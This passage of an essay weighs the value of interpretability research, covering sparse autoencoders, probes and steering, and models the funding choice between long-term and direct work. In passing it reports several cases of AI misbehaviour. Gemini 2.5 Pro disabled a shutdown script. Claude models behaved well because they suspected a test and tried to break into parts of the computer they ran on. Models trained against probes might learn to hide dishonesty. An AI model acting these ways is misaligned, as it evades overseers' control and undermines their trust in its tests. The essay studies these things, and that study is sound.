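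One job was to detect the concept in a text. The score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect. The other was to steer the model so that it worked the concept into its answers. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and Wu and colleagues combined the three with a harmonic mean:

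3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. One that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a model fails if it writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (0.5–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model directly (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training of the model (LoRA, a cheap form of it) | – | 0.615 |
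| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with the feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

For steering, such as getting a model to mention baseball, prompting scored more than five times as high as the sparse autoencoder (SAE). For detection, the SAE did worse than methods that took far fewer resources to build.

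The SAE's poor result is partly due to its feature labels. An automatic system wrote them, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often picked up on individual words and missed broader concepts. When they used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, barely above that of a program that counted words, and steering did not improve. The program's high score suggests that the test was easy, because the AI system used telltale words when it wrote texts about a concept.

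### Probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help people build good probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. On each task, they compared five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, with probes that used only the 16 or 128 most relevant SAE features.

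Reporting only the best test result from dozens of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task by its results on validation data, and only then looked at the test results. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With SAE probes available, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can lower the average because a method that does well on validation data by chance may be chosen over a better one.

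Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes on poor data, where a probe built from a few meaningful features might do better because it has less room to learn irrelevant patterns. They tried training sets as small as two examples, sets in which only 5 percent of the examples were positive, and sets in which they had flipped up to half of the labels. They also tested on changed data, for example by translating the text into another language. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the team called it reasonable to keep working towards more ambitious SAEs, as long as nobody confused this with a belief that the current ones were great.

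### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task with an obvious safety use, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, while others looked harmful but were not, such as a prompt asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. The final test used datasets and jailbreaks that the probes had not seen, because a detector is of little use if a new jailbreak defeats it.

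The linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, where Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The SAEs also seem to discard relevant information, since a linear probe using an SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored up to 0.048 lower on new prompts than one using the original activations.

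Apollo Research had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. A team at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAEs in spotting requests for biological misuse, because its SAE probes could use evidence from the whole prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues showed that probes without SAEs could also use evidence from the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer, and the DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

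Marks thought this test showed less about SAEs than the DeepMind team claimed. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into meaningful parts might not produce better probes, so the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks is probably right about what one experiment can show, but the result still counts against the claim of near-term usefulness. Marks himself wrote that when an obvious method from outside the field works better, researchers should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they had thought.

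Linear probes are hard to classify. They work well, need little compute and read a model's activations, so an advocate could count them among the field's useful products. Marks would not, because someone who uses a probe only as a classifier learns nothing about how the model works. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio were using linear probes by 2016, before anyone had applied SAEs to language models. The long-term program therefore contributed little to the most useful tool in these tests.

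Marks also described a use that simpler methods might not match. Suppose a model has learned to tell people what they want to hear. On most questions this produces the same answers as honesty, so ordinary data cannot distinguish the two. If researchers could find both mechanisms inside the model, they might be able to remove one. Marks and his colleagues had tried a similar approach on a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the gender-related features without labelled examples of gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, not that the idea was wrong. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating the right data as into interpretability.

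### What changed in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reexamined the AxBench result and blamed the labels. They used posts from eleven forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for an SAE feature that was active in posts with the tag and inactive in others. They kept the 50 best matches, chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and scored the results the same way Wu and colleagues had.

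On several forums, SAE steering came close to the original study's LoRA score of about 0.6 for the larger Gemma model. Surprisingly, features chosen only because they matched a topic also steered the model towards it. This is good evidence that at least some SAE features affect what the model writes, and that Wu and colleagues underestimated them.

The comparison still favors SAEs more than it appears to. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting also improved with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. Their method also needs a labelled dataset and keeps only the best matches, which gives up some of the benefit of a tool meant to find unlabelled concepts. Even so, prompting remained ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "an exercise in controlled damage" to the model, more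 useful for research than in a finished product.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem. SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the features that the researchers had built into artificial data. They used artificial data because nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real language model, so nobody can check how many an SAE has found. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it is a poor result for a method meant to find the concepts a model really contains.

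By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its strategy as well as its tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a safety goal, and its scope includes much work outside mechanistic interpretability. It has moved towards pursuing practical benefits directly rather than as spinoffs of a long-term program.

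Some people in the field think this gives up too much. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who try both to understand a model and to improve a score end up prioritizing the score. Its example is a tool that puts a model's activations into words. Users cannot trace which part of the activations led to a given explanation, and the explanation may describe thoughts the model did not have.

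### Two uses on released models

Smith and colleagues found one real use for SAEs, spotting a flaw in their data, while preparing a test of how well probes detect harmful requests. They had taken harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another, and looked at which SAE features best separated the two. One of the best was a feature for question marks, because the harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions. A probe could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They cleaned the data, which also helped the linear probes that later outperformed the SAE probes.

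The SAE ran on Gemma 2, but the error it revealed was in the data, so the same method can check data meant for a different model. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would ever have noticed the problem using only linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar errors by collecting the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. The SAE saved some time and may have prevented a mistake, but a simpler tool could probably have done the same job.

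Anthropic used steering on one of its Claude Sonnet models to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model may behave well only because it suspects a test, which makes its good results weaker evidence of how it will treat real users. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. With steering, testers can instead weaken the model's internal signs of suspicion, rerun the tests and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

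Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cited this case to support his team's change of strategy, because simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. The tool gave Anthropic a check that conversation with the model could not easily provide. However, Wu and colleagues found that every steering method they tried made models worse at following instructions as they increased its strength. If a steered model behaves badly, testers therefore have to rule out that steering simply damaged it, for example by comparing it with the same model steered equally hard in a random direction.

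## Does the big-science record count against the interpretability argument?

The record of the big science programs does not refute the interpretability researchers' argument, because they seldom defend the long program by its by-products. The record matters more for funders who pay for that program because they want the tools. Those funders are relying on a spinoff argument and have to answer the same four questions.

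### What the tools owe to the long program

The best example of a useful tool is the steering Anthropic used to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions) in Anthropic's tests rose from zero to about 8 percent after the steering.

Anthropic could probably have had this tool without the long program. Its researchers derived the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on which the field had spent far more effort, did no better. But DeepMind's team thinks interpretability researchers were the right people for the job because they had learned to work with a model's internals. That skill may be the program's most valuable spinoff so far. Nobody has estimated how much later other engineers would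 have acquired it, just as nobody estimated how many years Fermilab saved the makers of MRI magnets.

Credit for the results is also hard to divide. Anthropic ran a similar check on a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. *The Story So Far*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post surveying the field's tools, reports that weakening the model's signs of suspicion modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. But the post credits less obvious tests, which Anthropic also wrote, with a definitive solution.

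A good deal of interpretability work has led nowhere. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" in how it measured progress. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites an earlier DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task, but the explanation held up less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

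We have better evidence about the direct route for interpretability than for any of the older programs. Nobody built a rival to Apollo that aimed only at better electronics, but interpretability researchers routinely compare their tools with simpler ones, and the simpler ones have mostly won. DeepMind's team describes a case where it didn't need to look inside the model. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown did, it always complied.

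### A rule for comparing two teams

Suppose a funder can give the same money and people to either of two teams. One team works directly on near-term tools and produces tools worth d. The other tries to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It produces by-products worth b along the way and has a probability p of reaching its goal, which would be worth V. On average, the long program is the better choice when b + pV is greater than d, or

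pV > d − b.

The cost drops out because it is the same for both teams. If d is $10 million, b is $6 million and p is 2 percent, the goal has to be worth more than $4 million/0.02, or $200 million. Without any by-products, it would have to be worth more than $10 million/0.02, or $500 million. By-products therefore reduce how much the goal must be worth. They justify the program by themselves only if b is at least as large as d, which would mean that a team aiming at something else had produced tools as valuable as those of a team trying to make them.

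This table gives the value that the goal must exceed when d is $10 million.

| By-products (b) | p = 0.5% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| $3 million | $1,400 million | $350 million | $70 million |
| $6 million | $800 million | $200 million | $40 million |
| $9 million | $200 million | $50 million | $10 million |

Nobody has measured b or d, but the test results suggest that b is well below d for SAEs. b may be even lower than the scores imply. A steering method that scores a fifth as high as prompting is worth less than a fifth as much, because anyone who only wants steering will use prompting.

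The chance of success matters more than the by-products over most of the table. Raising b from zero to $6 million cuts the required value by a factor of 2.5, while raising p from 0.5 to 10 percent cuts it by a factor of 20. Researchers' estimates of p differ by at least a factor of 20, so a funder would learn more from a better estimate of p than from a longer list of tools.

The rule also assumes that the direct team has no chance of reaching the goal. DeepMind's team would not accept this, since it also wants advanced AI to turn out well and thinks that complete reverse-engineering isn't necessary for that. If the direct team has its own chance p′ of achieving something as valuable, the long program wins when

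(p − p′)V > d − b.

With p at 2 percent, p′ at 1 percent and b at $6 million, the required value doubles to $400 million. The correction is essential for people who think success would prevent a catastrophe. If V is $1 trillion, the original rule favours the long program whenever p is above 0.0004 percent, so almost any ambitious program would pass. Under the corrected rule, the choice depends on which team is more likely to succeed. By-products worth a few million dollars hardly affect that choice, so people have less reason to cite them the more they value the goal.

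### Where interpretability differs from a collider

Interpretability is far cheaper than the big science programs. Astral Codex Ten says that "tens of millions of dollars" went into the field after a breakthrough in 2023, a loose figure that may be too low. If the field has 300 researchers, each costing $400,000 a year, it spends $120 million a year on staff alone. Even at that rate, it would take about 90 years to spend the nearly $11 billion the Super Collider was expected to cost.

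Interpretability's small budget weakens one of the critics' arguments. Alvin Weinberg wanted to apply his external criteria only when a science became expensive, and on that view society could support ambitious interpretability as it supports pure mathematics. A funder can also divide the money. A half-built collider produces no results, but a field of several hundred people can put some on near-term tools and others on complete reverse-engineering. The funder then has to decide which kind of work should get the next researcher.

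Researchers may be scarcer than money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people in technical AI safety has grown by 21 percent a year, and puts interpretability among the three largest categories. But the field is still small. In Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), safety teams make up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of five large AI companies. The online edition of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) puts the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers in pragmatic interpretability. These figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. If they are about right, moving ten people from the ambitious program to the direct one would enlarge the direct one by 17 to 33 percent. Weinberg had the same worry about physicists, that those working on one program are unavailable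 for another.

Not everyone would be equally useful after moving. DeepMind's team suspects that the field does too much curiosity-driven science because researchers enjoy it. If so, some of them might do much worse work on near-term tools. Suppose b is $2 million and p is 2 percent. The long-term goal then has to be worth more than $400 million for researchers who would produce direct tools worth $10 million, but only more than $150 million for those who would produce half as much. The better choice under the rule can therefore differ from one researcher to another.

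AI companies also use the tools they pay for, which Webre found to be one of the conditions for success in government technology programs. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic examined Mythos Preview with a probe, an SAE and an activation verbalizer, an AI system trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. The SAE found features for security risks and unsafe code that were active when the model tried to break into parts of the computer it was running on. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, because it had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid. A company that uses its own tools can quickly discover that it has misinterpreted a feature. But a direct team in the same company would have the same advantage, so using the tools in-house raises d as well as b.

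Time is a greater problem for interpretability than for a collider. Arb Research lists company leaders' forecasts for fully automating AI research, which run from mid-2027 to 2035. DeepMind's team gives real weight to human-level AI arriving within two to five years but also considers what to do if it is 20 years away. Amodei expects his brain scan for AI between 2030 and 2035. In the first example, if the chance of succeeding early enough to help drops from 2 percent to 1 percent, the goal has to be worth $400 million instead of $200 million. An online commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao's defence of the long program, pointed out that AI systems may soon do much of the research. The technology that sets the deadline could then also speed up the work, which was never true of fusion.

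The most important difference is that an interpretability tool can be evidence about the goal. Cheaper magnets would have told Congress nothing about whether the Higgs boson existed, but a method that fails to find simple concepts in a model today is less likely to find deception in a better model later. Suppose a funder gives the long program a 10 percent chance of success. The funder thinks that a program on course to succeed would have an 80 percent chance of having produced a tool that beats simple methods by now, and that a failing program would have a 30 percent chance. If there is no such tool, the chance of success falls to

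(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 3%.

But if even a successful program would have just a 40 percent chance of having produced such a tool by this stage, the chance of success falls only to about 9 percent. So poor near-term results can count heavily against the goal or hardly at all, depending on how early one expects useful tools. Much of the dispute within the field is about how early to expect them.

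### Pragmatists, ambitious researchers and sceptics

DeepMind's team expects useful results early. It measures progress on proxy tasks and asks researchers to try the simplest methods first. Researchers may explore out of curiosity, but after a set period, which the team aims to keep to two weeks, they should check whether they have found anything that works on a task. The team adopted this approach after learning little from months of making SAEs more accurate and much more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests. It considers ambitious research one bet among several and doesn't call for it to stop, but thinks the next researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

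Gao replies that the ambitious program already has good ways to measure progress. Researchers can test whether a circuit explains a behaviour by disabling the rest of the network and seeing whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is progress by the field's own measure, but the team achieved it by training new models designed to be easy to understand. Gao guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models. He also writes that every current technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of.

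He defends the goal by arguing that understanding should last longer than a tool. Advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. DeepMind's team doubts that the difference will be so large, and expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current ones if they arrive soon.

A second argument for ambition is that training a model against a tool's warnings may make the tool less reliable. If developers punish a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, the model may learn to represent dishonesty in a way the probe misses. Another participant in the discussion of Gao's essay argued that this limits how useful the pragmatic tools can become, and that deeper understanding could let developers correct a problem at its source. The argument is plausible, but it depends on reaching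 that understanding, which Gao admits "might not even be possible".

*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?*, a reply to DeepMind's team, makes a similar point about the size of the potential benefit. Ambitious work might produce guarantees, such as proof that a model reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work may only strengthen existing safety methods. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gives the counterargument that high reliability may be out of reach by any method, and recommends combining several imperfect methods that fail in different ways. Under the rule, a guarantee has a very large V and a very small p, while a better chance of catching deception has a smaller V and a larger p. Neither essay estimates these values.

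The sceptics think p is close to zero. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who also advises the AI company xAI, and Hiscott argue that large neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. If a paragraph could explain a modern model, which takes up terabytes, engineers could presumably have built something much simpler. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases where accidents tend to happen.

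This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but researchers may only want to know one thing about it, such as whether it is lying. A critic in the discussion of Gao's essay replied that being certain about even one question requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer, which again requires understanding all of it. In the critic's view, researchers who settle for good evidence instead of certainty are no longer clearly doing anything different from the pragmatists.

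Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointments in interpretability research. One is the saliency map, which is supposed to show which parts of an image a model relied on. A 2020 study found that the maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should scale it down. They would prefer research on patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Hendrycks helped develop that approach, so he has an interest in the comparison.

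The Sonnet 4.5 case came later and fits their view better than it seems to. The project clearly benefited from work with model internals, but the method that succeeded used a direction across many neurons, found by comparing prompts, which is close to what they recommend. DeepMind's team itself says the project was not mechanistic interpretability. A comment on the team's essay, apparently by Hendrycks, called the team's change of course "entirely foreseeable".

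Other researchers object to giving up on theory. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, compares AI research without deep theories to epidemiology without genetics, and calls scepticism about theories in general a bad long-term bet. This is a good reply to someone who only wants to improve models by trial and error. It is less effective against Hendrycks and Hiscott, who also want theories, but at a higher level than neurons and circuits. Genetics also helped epidemiology because it was the right kind of theory, and the dispute is about whether circuits are the right kind.

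*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a middle course between the ambitious and pragmatic programs. Researchers would train an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations, with the information passing through a short list of concepts that people can read. The assistant would need to understand the model, and people could check its answers. The activation verbalizers that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview are related tools, and Astral Codex Ten calls them close to the state of the art. But a verbalizer cannot show how it arrives at its reports, so it can be very useful to a company without giving people much of the understanding that the long program was supposed to provide.

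By September 2026, neither the optimists nor the sceptics had clearly won. Astral Codex Ten judged interpretability tools good enough "to help around the edges", but not to rely on as a solution. That month, OpenAI drew criticism for design choices in GPT-6 that seemed to make the model's written reasoning less informative. Some people suggested monitoring the model with interpretability instead, but experts in the field said it wasn't good enough yet.

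### How by-products could bend the program

A program that justifies its funding by its by-products has a reason to produce more of them, and this can make it less likely to reach its goal. Suppose the goal is worth $300 million, the chance of reaching it is 3 percent, and the by-products are worth $2 million. The program is then worth $11 million ($9 million for the chance of success plus $2 million for the by-products), slightly more than the $10 million a direct team is worth. If its managers move people to near-term tools before a funding review, the by-products might rise to $5 million while the chance of success falls to 1.5 percent. The program would then have more than twice as much to show the reviewers, but it would be worth only $9.5 million, and the funder would do better with the direct team.

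*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and reviewers compare the result with simple methods that avoid that work. Only projects that beat the simple methods on a score survive, whether or not they explain anything. The essay advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

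One critic of DeepMind's essay worried more broadly that asking what use research will have steers people away from the most important discoveries. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both claims can be true, because a few discoveries may account for much of the value while most projects make small gains. But examples like Newton leave out the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing, just as NASA's *Spinoff* leaves out the products that failed.

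Google DeepMind's team concedes part of the criticism. It answers the objection that it prefers quick wins to breakthroughs with "We think this might be true!" and reports that its members disagree. It thinks some of the field should do research driven only by curiosity. It also warns that researchers can become too attached to a proxy task. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model's open admissions of lying could get a perfect score and miss any serious deception.

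The team distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, which aims at practical use. The team's tasks are only supposed to show whether the research is making progress, so researchers should change a task when it stops showing that. They can do this more easily when nobody's budget depends on the score. When asked whether it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google, the team said that it had a lot of autonomy and that people outside AI companies had recommended the same approach. Outsiders can't verify the team's autonomy, but the recommendations are easier to check because the team names several of the people who made them, including Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt.
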